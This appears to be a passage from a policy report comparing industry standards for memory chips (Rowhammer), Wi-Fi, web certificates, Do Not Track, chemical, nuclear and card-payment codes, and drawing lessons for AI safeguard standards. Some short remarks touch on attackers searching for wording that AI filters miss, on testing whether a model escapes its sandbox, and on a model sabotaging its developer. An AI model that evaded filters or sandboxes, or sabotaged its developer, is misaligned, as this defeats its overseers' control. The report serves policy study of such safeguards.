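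The critics aren't neutral either, since Microsoft buys a lot of memory for its cloud business and would benefit if the makers disclosed more. Its researchers also report the makers' motives second-hand, and Loughlin and colleagues, some of whom also work at Microsoft, qualify their own explanations with "perhaps" and "possibly". There are practical difficulties as well, because layouts differ between products and a controller would need to track rows that the maker had moved during repairs. Cojocar, who worked on the Microsoft paper before writing for Intel, reports with Leong that moved rows have made Intel's own protection less accurate.

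The loss of speed gave each maker a reason to wait for the others. Shilov notes that Intel acknowledged in its patent application that each access takes longer. Fiedler and colleagues cite research in which the counting feature slowed programs significantly and could let an attacker disrupt the machine by triggering pauses. A maker that was alone in adopting counting would have had to sell slower memory against rivals that advertised "unlimited" tolerance. A shared requirement removes this disadvantage only if it applies to every maker.

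Responsibility was also divided. Memory makers design the chips and processor companies design the controllers, while cloud companies and their customers suffer the attacks. Intel's *Rowhammer and the Responsibility of Platform Leadership* (2026) describes the flaw as originating in memory, "something no single platform vendor fully controls". The memory makers, in their guidance, asked for external support. Both positions are accurate, and they made it easy for each side to wait for the other. The counting feature needs a new chip and a new controller that work together, so no company could have introduced it alone.

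The critics have a much stronger case that the secret layouts kept other companies from building better defences than that Target Row Refresh itself delayed the standard. The timing is consistent with a delay, since the makers declared the problem solved in 2014, Frigo and colleagues disproved this in April 2020, and JEDEC published its system-level guidance eleven months later. A maker that could sell its chips as safe also had less to lose from a long committee process, as in the waiting game. But JEDEC could already discuss Refresh Management in March 2021, and companies need time to agree on a shared command, so they had probably started work before the makers' claims were disproved. Proof would require minutes or testimony that members resisted a standard because they already had a fix to sell, and the critics offer neither.

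### The standard after publication

Two years after JEDEC published the counting feature, customers still couldn't be sure of getting it. In its post on Phoenix, written before May 2026, Google reported that current DDR5 systems did not support it. The company expected the feature in upcoming versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, a low-power type of memory.

Cojocar and Leong confirmed in July 2026 that the feature is optional in DDR5. The test mode that helps a buyer verify the counters is optional too. A maker can therefore follow the DDR5 standard and leave out its main protection against Rowhammer. Fiedler and colleagues doubt that makers will adopt the feature widely, because many entered an unlimited tolerance under the earlier standard. Large buyers could change this. Google helped define the feature and buys enough memory to require it as a condition of purchase.

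Another protection is Directed Refresh Management, in which the memory controller identifies a row that may be under attack and the chip refreshes the rows around it. Cojocar and Leong write that the DDR5 specification doesn't allow a computer to have this and the counting feature switched on together. Yet their main advice is to use several layers of protection, because any one may fail. The owner loses little by giving up Directed Refresh Management if the counters work perfectly, but he would need it if they were faulty, and without the optional test mode he may not discover the fault.

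To protect computers whose memory chips can't be changed, Fiedler and colleagues propose limiting how fast an untrusted program can access each section of memory, so that it never reaches *N*. They estimate that this would slow such programs by 0% to 9.4% in realistic tests. But the method needs a small change to processors, and on current hardware a secure version made some programs take more than four times as long. It also depends on knowing *N*, which researchers keep finding to be lower than they had thought.

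Intel now works with independent laboratories that test memory for Rowhammer resistance on its platforms. Cojocar and Leong acknowledge that such tests have not historically been a standard part of checking memory, although Intel first saw the failures in 2012. A redesigned memory cell may largely remove the flaw, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that it is still years from production, and older memory will stay in use long after that.

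### What carries over to AI safeguards

Like Target Row Refresh, AI developers' classifiers are private and partly secret designs, so the experience with memory is a reason for caution when a developer reports that no known attack works. No known attack worked on any of the 42 memory modules when Frigo and colleagues began, but 13 of them failed once the team had studied the protection.

A fixed setting can also become outdated. The random refresh would have needed a higher *p* for each more sensitive generation of chips. An AI standard would likewise need a rule for tightening its requirements as models become more dangerous or attackers get better tools. If the standard lets developers set their own value, the committee should expect some to choose the equivalent of "unlimited".

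Memory chips and controllers from different companies must use the same commands, so memory makers already had a committee and a commercial need to keep it working. AI developers lack this reason to agree, so an AI committee may find agreement even harder than the memory committee did, which took ten years.

AI developers can repair mistakes more easily than chip makers, because they can replace a filter on their own servers within days, while a memory chip may stay in a computer for years. A weak filter need not do lasting harm if somebody discovers the weakness and the developer fixes it.

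The most important difference between memory chips and language models is that anyone can measure a flipped bit. A tester writes known data into memory, runs a program and reads the data back. If a 1 has become a 0, the maker and its critics have to agree that it happened. This let university researchers use modules they had bought to disprove the claims of companies that supplied nearly the whole market. Someone who tests a language model has to judge whether an answer is harmful and detailed enough to help an attacker, so a developer can dispute the result.

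AI filters have no close equivalent to the probability formula either, because an attacker can't predict a random memory refresh but can search in advance for wording that a filter misses.

Some AI failures are nearly as easy to measure as a flipped bit. To test a sandbox, an engineer could put a file on a computer the model isn't supposed to reach, run the model, and check whether the file has changed.

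## Wi-Fi, web certificates and Do Not Track

Memory makers kept their first fixes secret, and a shared protection took ten years. In three other cases from computing, companies also acted without a committee's agreement, with very different results. A Wi-Fi trade group published a temporary fix before a committee had finished the full standard, which later replaced it. Apple imposed a limit on web certificates a few months after another committee had rejected it, and that committee then adopted the limit. Browser makers built their own protections against online tracking after a third committee failed to agree on what tracking was.

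### A temporary fix for Wi-Fi

The IEEE's first Wi-Fi standard included a form of encryption called WEP. It relied on a fixed key that users seldom changed, and in 2001 researchers showed how an eavesdropper could work out the key from the network's traffic. An IEEE task group was already drafting a replacement, 802.11i. Individual engineers vote in the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, and a draft needs 75% approval, so the group couldn't publish even the best proposal without enough votes.

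The Wi-Fi Alliance, a non-profit association with more than 170 member companies, decides which products may carry the "Wi-Fi Certified" label, after an independent laboratory has tested that they work together. In the autumn of 2002 it announced Wi-Fi Protected Access, or WPA. The Alliance's chairman, Dennis Eaton, expected the IEEE to need about another year, which he called "a little too long" in Internet News' *WPA*.

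According to QNX's *Using WPA/WPA2 for authentication and encryption*, the Alliance built WPA from the parts of the third 802.11i draft that existing equipment could run. A family could still type one password into all its devices, but WPA generated a separate key for each device and replaced it every time the device connected. Manufacturers could use a software update to add WPA to most products already on sale.

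WPA was less secure because it had to work with old equipment. The IEEE's draft included a stronger encryption method, AES, but WPA left it out because most access points lacked the extra processor it needed. WPA also left out protection for the messages that disconnect a device from the network. Internet News' *WPA Security Enhancements* describes another weakness, which let someone make an access point cut off all its users for a minute by sending two packets a second with the wrong key. The cutoff was meant as a defense against intruders, but it allowed attackers to shut down a network they couldn't get into.

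Not everyone got the fix. The Alliance required WPA only in products submitted for certification from then on, and manufacturers decided whether to update older ones. People whose router manufacturer didn't provide an update had to keep using WEP or buy a new router.

WPA is the clearest example so far of a private measure that served as a stopgap. The full standard followed in June 2004, and from March 2006 the Alliance required new products to support it, under the name WPA2. Researchers published the first practical attack on WPA's encryption, a limited one, in 2008, after manufacturers had had four years to build the replacement.

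However, the standard was late. When the Alliance announced WPA, Stuart Kerry, the chair of the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, expected 802.11i by the middle of 2003, but it took about a year longer. WPA may have contributed to the delay by making the problem less urgent, as income or savings from a private measure do in the waiting game. But committees often miss their dates without such a measure, and the timing doesn't show whether WPA played a part.

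WPA was unlikely to stop the standard altogether, for several reasons. It was a subset of the draft, so no company had a competing design to defend. The Alliance had also said publicly that a second version with the full standard would follow, and everyone could see what the first one lacked. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to fix security too, since they could expect to sell more equipment if they did. Bill Carney of Texas Instruments, which made Wi-Fi chips, called security "the biggest roadblock to adoption". AI developers have a weaker commercial incentive to improve their filters.

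Waiting might have been worse for the standard than acting. Higgins argued in *WPA*, a commentary from the time, that if the industry had waited another year or two, the market would have chosen a solution by itself or split in ways that would take years to repair. This is speculation, but such a split would resemble what happened when each memory maker designed its own protection against Rowhammer.

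### Why a browser maker can set a rule alone

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. That computer sends a certificate, a small file from a company called an issuer, which has checked that the bank controls its web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if it traces back to an issuer on a list of trusted ones. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep such a list and decide which issuers are on it.

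Certificates expire because the facts in them go out of date. Suppose a shop gives up its web address and somebody else buys it. The shop's old certificate may still be valid, and whoever holds its secret key could impersonate the new owner. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but browsers don't reliably detect this, so the expiry date is often the only protection that works.

Certificate issuers and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers and similar companies. Website owners, who buy and install the certificates, have no voting category of their own.

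The CA/Browser Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. The Forum later reduced the limit to 39 months, and in March 2017 its *Ballot 193* (2017) lowered it to 825 days. A proposal for a limit of about one year had failed the month before, according to *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes* by Scott Helme, a security researcher who has long argued for shorter certificate lifetimes.

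Google tried again in 2019 with a limit of 398 days on how long certificates could last. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) pointed out that an issuer could rely on a check of the applicant's details for 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825. A mistake could therefore survive for about four and a half years. All seven browser makers and similar companies voted in favour. Among the issuers, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained. The proposal failed because it needed 21 of the 31 votes that issuers cast.

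Entrust Datacard, one of the issuers that voted no, explained its vote in *Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019). It complained that the browser makers had offered no comprehensive security analysis. It also cited surveys by three issuers, in which 82% of 3,850 customers opposed the change. In two of the surveys, between 70% and 75% of customers used no automation to replace their certificates, so a shorter limit meant more manual work. Entrust proposed that a special committee, including website owners, decide by consensus whether and when to shorten certificate lifetimes.

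The surveys were good evidence that the change would be a nuisance but weak evidence that it was wrong, because they covered the people who would do the work and not the website visitors who would get most of the benefit. Entrust's first complaint is harder to dismiss, because the browser makers had listed real problems with long certificates but hadn't estimated how much harm a 398-day limit would prevent.

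### Apple imposes the limit that the Forum rejected

In February 2020, at a meeting of the Forum, Apple announced that it would enforce the 398-day limit anyway. On 3 March, Clint Wilson confirmed for Apple in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020) that the rule would cover certificates issued from 1 September. According to Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020), Safari would not trust a certificate that broke the rule, and Apple's operating systems might stop trusting the issuer.

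In *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, Helme put Safari's share of the browser market at about 18% and judged this large enough for Apple to impose the rule alone. Other browsers could still have accepted longer-lasting certificates, but a website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor, and few online shops would buy one that turned away almost a fifth of their customers. Apple's rule therefore applied in practice to nearly the whole web.

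Google and Mozilla soon adopted the same limit, according to Qualys' *Reducing SSL/TLS Certificate Lifespan to 398 Days* (2020). Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla wrote in the discussion of Apple's announcement that she would have preferred an agreement in the Forum, but that "the ball is already rolling".

Some participants in that discussion also found Apple's rule badly drafted. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, a certificate issuer, objected that Apple's email and its support article differed slightly, that its formal policy didn't mention the limit, and that nobody had explained how to report a violation. Another participant had met someone who wrongly believed that existing two-year certificates would stop working on iPhones after a year. A committee would probably have caught these problems, since its members must comment on the exact words before they vote.

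In July 2020 the Forum voted on a proposal to add the browser makers' separate rules to its common requirements. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) records 15 issuers in favour, four against and one abstaining. Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign. The four that voted no had also voted no in 2019.

These votes don't prove that seven issuers had changed their minds about 398 days. The proposal bundled the limit with many other rules. In CA/Browser Forum's *VOTING BEGINS* (2020), HARICA, a Greek issuer that voted yes, called the proposal "overloaded" and the limit controversial. Voting no would also have achieved little, because Safari was going to reject longer-lived certificates from September whatever the Forum decided.

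The Forum's adoption of the limit still had some value. Auditors check issuers against the common requirements but not necessarily against each browser maker's own rules. Issuers could also follow one text, whereas before they had to compare several and follow the strictest rule on each point. When GoDaddy later issued certificates that were valid for too long, Sleevi cited the Forum's requirement in *GoDaddy* and linked to an offending certificate in a public record, so anyone could check the complaint by subtracting one date from another.

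Apple's limit thus became the standard. The committee got a clear rule that companies could already comply with, but Apple had chosen the number in advance, and the issuers' objections had lost most of their force before the second vote.

### From 398 days to 47

In 2025 Apple proposed to cut the limit in steps to 47 days by March 2029. This time no issuer voted against the proposal. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers and all four browser makers voted in favour, and five issuers abstained. The first step, a limit of 200 days, took effect in March 2026.

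The security case was much the same as in 2019. A certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age, revocation often fails, and an issuer's mistakes last as long as the certificates that contain them. Another argument in the proposal was that websites with short-lived certificates can move away from an encryption method sooner if it is found to be weak. By 2029, issuers will have to check control of a web address again if the last check is more than ten days old. Certificates will then be able to rely on a check for at most 57 days, compared with 1,650 under the 2019 rules.

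If a website changes hands at a random moment in its certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, half of the lifetime will remain on average. This gives a rough estimate of what each step adds. The table's renewal counts assume that the owner always waits until the last day to renew.

| Maximum lifetime | Start date | Average time left after a change | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
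| 398 days | 1 September 2020 | 199 days | 0.9 |
| 200 days | 15 March 2026 | 100 days | 1.8 |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 | 50 days | 3.7 |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 | 23.5 days | 7.8 |

The first cut removes 99 days of exposure and adds about one renewal a year, while the last, from 100 days to 47, removes only 26.5 days and adds about four. Two of the issuers that abstained had doubts about this last step. SECOM, a Japanese issuer, wrote that it couldn't explain to customers why 47 days was better than 90 (Clint Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). TWCA, from Taiwan, thought the drop was too drastic and saw no way to show how large the risk would be at 100 days.

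TWCA also feared that some websites would give up encryption, since browsers show a full-page warning for an expired certificate but only a small one for an unencrypted site. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, did not think this was a reasonable concern. He replied to SECOM that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days, so websites should automate it, and a program can renew eight times a year as easily as once. This is a good answer for a website that can automate. IdenTrust, another issuer that abstained, accepted full automation for ordinary certificates but was unconvinced about those for which the issuer also checks the organisation behind the website. Helme replied that such certificates are a poor idea anyway, which doesn't help the organisations that use them.

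The transition will cost money, and a missed renewal can be expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*, recommends automation to prepare for shorter lifetimes and avoid outages. TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes* cites a CyberArk survey in which 72% of organisations had suffered at least one certificate-related outage in the previous year, before the limit fell to 200 days. CyberArk sells tools for managing certificates, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

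Even the final limit seems manageable for websites that renew automatically. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer whose certificates already last only 90 days, announced in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) that it will shorten them to 45 days by 2028, a year before the Forum's deadline. Its next step, to 64 days, is due in February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

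Most issuers voted against shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019, but nobody voted against a stricter version in 2025. Issuers had learned that browser makers could act without them, so voting no would achieve little beyond harming relations with the companies that decide whom to trust. Automation had also spread, and the proposal gave everyone four years to prepare. Davidson (2025), writing for DigiCert in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, says the proposal went through several versions, with changes in response to issuers and their customers. The votes alone can't show how much of the shift came from fear and how much from persuasion. The result resembles Farrell and Saloner's mixed system, in which talks go better because one side can commit by itself.

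### Do Not Track and the meaning of a word

Do Not Track is a browser setting. When a user turns it on, the browser adds a short line to every request it sends, telling websites and the advertising companies on their pages that the user doesn't want to be tracked. The signal doesn't block tracking, so it works only if the companies that receive it choose to comply.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, set up a working group in 2011 to define the Do Not Track signal and how companies should respond to it. The group worked by consensus and included browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates.

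Advertisers and privacy advocates couldn't agree on what "tracking" meant. Suppose someone reads an article about diabetes on a news page that contains an advertising company's code. Many advertisers thought the company should stop using the visit to choose advertisements but could still record it, for example to count views or detect fraud. Privacy advocates thought it shouldn't keep a record of the person at all. Engineers couldn't settle this with a test, because the two sides wanted different things from the signal.

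Microsoft made the argument worse in 2012 by switching the signal on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. Advertisers objected that the signal was supposed to express the user's choice, not Microsoft's. Microsoft could reply that tracking by default wasn't the user's choice either. The default also made a large commercial difference, because an advertising company might accept losing data on the few people who look for a setting, but not on everyone who never changes one. One of the standard's editors wrote a change that made Apache, a widely used program for running websites, ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser.

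A large coalition of advertising trade groups left the working group in 2013. The working group eventually agreed on a definition of tracking, which centres on collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts. But few companies honoured the Do Not Track signal, and it never became a full W3C standard. A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a company could comply by disclosing that it ignored it.

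Browser makers then turned to protections that don't depend on anyone's cooperation. Apple began to limit tracking in Safari in 2017, and Mozilla's Firefox has blocked many known trackers by default since 2019. Google planned to end Chrome's support for third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between sites, but later abandoned the plan. These private measures replaced the standard and differ according to each company's interests. Someone's protection therefore depends on which browser they use, and most people use Chrome.

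A similar signal succeeded once a law supported it. A group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations introduced Global Privacy Control in 2020. It is technically almost the same as Do Not Track, but California requires companies to treat it as a use of residents' legal right to stop the sale of their personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's Attorney General accused it, among other things, of ignoring the signal. Colorado also requires companies to honour it.

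Global Privacy Control limits tracking less than many privacy advocates wanted Do Not Track to. A website can still record what its own visitors do, as long as it doesn't sell or share the data in ways the law covers. But lawmakers had decided what the signal would mean, so the engineers only had to design a way to send it. The W3C's members had no authority to impose such a definition on one another.

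### Four differences between the cases

| | Wi-Fi encryption | Web certificates | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the goal agreed? | Yes: keep intruders out | Mostly; the dispute was about how short a lifetime should be | No |
| Could outsiders test the fix? | Yes, in a laboratory, although new attacks could still appear | Yes, by subtracting two dates | They could see the signal but not what a company did with the data |
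| Who could enforce it alone? | The Wi-Fi Alliance, for newly certified products | Any large browser maker | Nobody, until states gave a similar signal legal force |
| Who bore the cost? | Manufacturers, and owners of equipment that got no update | Website owners and issuers | Advertisers and the websites they pay |

Three cases are too few to show which difference matters most, especially as the favourable answers tend to occur in the same cases. Web certificates are the most useful of the three because the rule took effect even though the committee voted against it. This suggests that an actor with enough power can make up for a lack of consensus, at least where it can easily check compliance.

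Whoever has the power to enforce a rule must also be willing to use that power. Apple and Google could shorten certificate lifetimes with very little effort, because website owners would do most of the work. Google had similar power over tracking through Chrome, but it earns most of its money from advertising, and it didn't use that power in the same way. An enforcer that doesn't bear the burden of a rule is more likely to enforce it, but is also a poor judge of whether the rule is worth that burden. In 2019, Entrust cited surveys in a clumsy attempt to show the burden to companies that wouldn't bear it.

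### Who has a browser's power over AI?

The developer with a filter against computer break-ins doesn't need permission comparable to a browser's, because its model works whether or not another company approves of the filter. But some companies could refuse to carry, insure or buy the model.

In AI, cloud providers come closest to having the power that browser makers have over web certificates. Most AI developers rent computers from a few large companies, which could refuse to run models that hadn't passed a particular test. A developer can't easily move a very large model elsewhere in a week. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so these providers would be punishing companies they partly own. Google and Meta also run their own models in their own data centres. The cloud providers are therefore in a position more like Google's on tracking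 than Apple's on certificates.

Apple and Google have strong control over phone apps because they can remove a chatbot from their app stores. Removal would matter to a developer that sells mostly to consumers. It would do less to prevent misuse, because someone planning a break-in can still use the same model through a website or connect a program to it directly.

An insurer could charge a developer more for having a weak filter, or refuse coverage. Unlike a cloud provider, the insurer would lose money if the filter failed and somebody sued, so it has a reason to examine the filter closely. But it needs some way to estimate the chance of a large loss, and a rich developer could go without insurance. The insurer would also have no reason to care about harm that the developer doesn't have to pay for.

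A large buyer can write a test into its contracts. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that any single buyer has much influence, and they are probably right about a hospital or a bank. A national government is a better candidate because it buys for many departments at once and has some responsibility for people who aren't customers. But a developer could sell the government a well-protected version and keep a weaker filter for everyone else. Apple's rule was hard to evade this way because a website shows the same certificate to all its visitors.

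All four would face a more basic problem, because no cloud provider or government can read how well a filter works the way a browser reads the dates on a certificate. They would need something like a certificate for the filter, with a signed result from an independent laboratory that expires after a few months, or as soon as the developer changes the model substantially. A cloud provider could then check the signature and the date automatically. But the laboratory would first need an agreed test. A cloud provider that wrote the test by itself could make the same drafting mistakes as Apple, and a filter's performance is far harder to define than a number of days.

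## Industry codes in chemicals, nuclear power and card payments

Apple could impose its limit on web certificates because Safari would reject any certificate that broke it. Most industries have no company with that much power over the others, so their members sometimes write a safety code together and promise to follow it. A company has a reason to sign such a code and then do little, since it benefits from the industry's better reputation either way. Chemical makers, nuclear power operators and card networks have each tried to prevent this in very different ways.

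All three industries appear in a collection of several dozen short case studies that Holden Karnofsky commissioned for people working on AI standards. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024) links to those he had permission to share. He paid for most of them. His call for authors, *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, offered up to 50 hours' pay for each study ($3,750 at the lowest rate) and didn't require expertise in the subject. Authors could suggest topics, and Karnofsky was especially interested in standards that resembled what AI might need. The collection is therefore not a systematic sample, so it can help explain how a particular scheme works but not how often such schemes succeed.

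### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas. Estimates of the deaths range from 3,000 to 16,000, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, the collection's study of the chemical industry. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia also had a leak the following year. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

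A chemical company couldn't escape the industry's reputation through its own good record. Dow's Canadian branch found that people within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) quotes the head of the Canadian chemical association, who feared that if a paint company mishandled a chemical, "we will all be tarred by the same brush".

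Canada's chemical industry association made the Responsible Care programme compulsory for its members, and its American counterpart followed in 1989. The American members, eventually about 180 companies, committed to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. One of their aims was to avoid stricter laws.

The codes set process requirements. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices. Each member rated its own progress every year on a six-point scale, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so. One board member described its approach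 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts how companies can jointly punish another company.

The programme still put some pressure on members. A chief executive might have to explain to others at a meeting why his company was behind. Large companies taught smaller ones how to cut emissions, and some insurers offered discounts of up to 30% on cover for environmental damage.

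But a shared reputation is a weak incentive in a large group. Suppose a safety measure would cost one company $10 million and save the whole industry $900 million in lost trust. If 180 equal companies share the benefit, each gets $5 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't pay for the measure. If six companies share it, each gets $150 million, and any of them would pay. King and Lenox suggest that a company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from joining even if others do nothing.

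### Did members become safer?

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belong to the association. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to those with lower legal limits on how much a company can spill before it must report the accident. The limit is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or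 below that level.

Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, but members did not.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than it sounds. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, though that estimate relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the programme didn't make members improve faster than other companies.

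The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period. An association could therefore publish an accurate graph of falling pollution even if its code had achieved nothing. Judging whether a code worked requires comparing members with non-members.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. The main difficulty was that companies choose whether to join the industry code. If heavy polluters join more often, members can look worse than non-members even if the code reduces their pollution. The usual solution is to find something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the pollution of the plant being studied, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. This works only if those characteristics and the plant's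 pollution don't share a cause, such as bad management throughout the company.

Von Knebel quotes their estimate that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to losing three to four years of normal progress. Members may have relaxed because the code protected them from outside pressure. Von Knebel cites another study which found that members had fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones.

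*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and reached a more favourable result, finding that membership improved safety. One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its staff and gets into the news, while the harm from routine pollution falls mostly on outsiders. A code without penalties can help a company do what is already in its interest. If that explanation is right, an AI code might do more to stop a model from sabotaging its own developer than to stop it from helping criminals attack a hospital.

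### Certification arrives after fourteen years

Responsible Care became stricter partly because laws had come to require most of its content. Von Knebel reports that the legally required share rose from about 13% in the programme's early years to about 75% by 2000, so members could no longer claim to be doing much more than they had to. Its critics had also become harder to ignore. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that when Lenox presented new results that year, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council, the association's new name, replied that the old codes had been replaced and that a new security programme had outside verification.

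In 2003, the Council gave every member two years to get a certificate from an outside auditor or face removal. King, citing a federal government report, later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped the programme improve.

Members could choose their own auditors, who visited only some of each member's sites. A company with 40 sites had to have at least six checked. If one of the 40 was badly run and the auditor picked six at random, the chance of missing it was 34 in 40, or 85%. With three bad sites, the chance of missing all of them was still about 61%. A headquarters review might reveal the problem, but it would depend on records that the bad sites had supplied.

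Companies that choose their auditors may also look for a lenient one. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop about standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices, warns of this and proposes that an accreditation body check the certifiers. Without such a body, an honest auditor who fails too many companies can lose customers to a more lenient one.

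There is little evidence that certification worked. Von Knebel cites a 2019 study that found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The favourable result on accidents can't be due to certification because the data end in 2001, before certification began. An auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without confirming that it pollutes less, and AI certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 have the same limitation.

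Responsible Care had a clearer influence on later regulation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the association added a security code that required members to assess how vulnerable their plants were and protect the riskiest ones first. Federal rules on chemical plant security later followed much the same sequence of steps. But the government used its own inspectors to check compliance, whereas the code had allowed firefighters, police or insurance auditors to verify the work.

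### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators. They visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and give it a grade.

The institute shows the grades to the chief executives of all member companies, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who understand what a low grade means. A low grade can also cost money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considers the institute's assessments. The public doesn't see the reports. Chemical companies rated themselves, so even their fellow members had less reliable information.

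Joseph Rees explained why operators accepted this in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant and bring expensive new rules for all of them. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. A well-run company therefore had a strong financial reason to worry about careless operators elsewhere.

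Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company a severe private assessment, and its top executives soon left. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that the institute has twice revealed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

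Rees considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns, a rough sign of trouble at a plant, became much rarer in the decade after Three Mile Island. But every operator joined the institute, so there are no non-members for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after the accident, and operators gained experience. Operators also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off. Nobody has separated the institute's contribution from these other causes.

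Expert inspectors can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed the damage in time.

### A checklist for anyone who takes cards

When thieves steal card numbers from a shop's computers, much of the loss falls on the banks that issued the cards. Shops therefore had too little reason to protect the numbers, and the card networks began to write security rules for them. At first, each network had its own requirements. In December 2004 the networks merged these into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain it.

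The standard has twelve main requirements, including changing default passwords, encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and testing security regularly. A commenter on Karnofsky's call suggested it as a model for AI because it deals with deliberate attackers whose methods aren't fully known in advance. The developer with a filter against computer break-ins faces the same problem.

The networks enforce the standard through contracts. A shop needs a bank to process its card payments, and the bank needs the network's permission. If the shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that continues to break the rules can lose the ability to take cards, which would ruin many businesses. The largest shops need a detailed assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

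Despite this threat, many companies let their protections lapse. Verizon, which sells security assessments, reported that 55.4% of the organisations it checked in 2016 met every requirement, but only 27.9% did in 2019. Verizon's customers are not a random sample of shops, and an organisation could fail by missing a single control. The figures still suggest that passing the yearly assessment is easier than staying compliant for the rest of the year.

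Retailers have long complained that the standard moves risk from the card networks and banks to them. The best-known case for this view is Heartland, an American payment processor that passed its assessment in 2008. That same year, hackers broke in and stole data from about 130 million cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach became public. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

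That record isn't strong evidence that the standard works. If 72% of companies fail to comply at any given time, as in Verizon's 2019 figures, then about 72% of breached companies would be non-compliant even if the standard made no difference. Investigators also look much harder after a breach, when they know how the thieves got in and can search for the requirement that should have stopped them. To test the standard properly, someone would have to examine similar unbreached companies just as closely.

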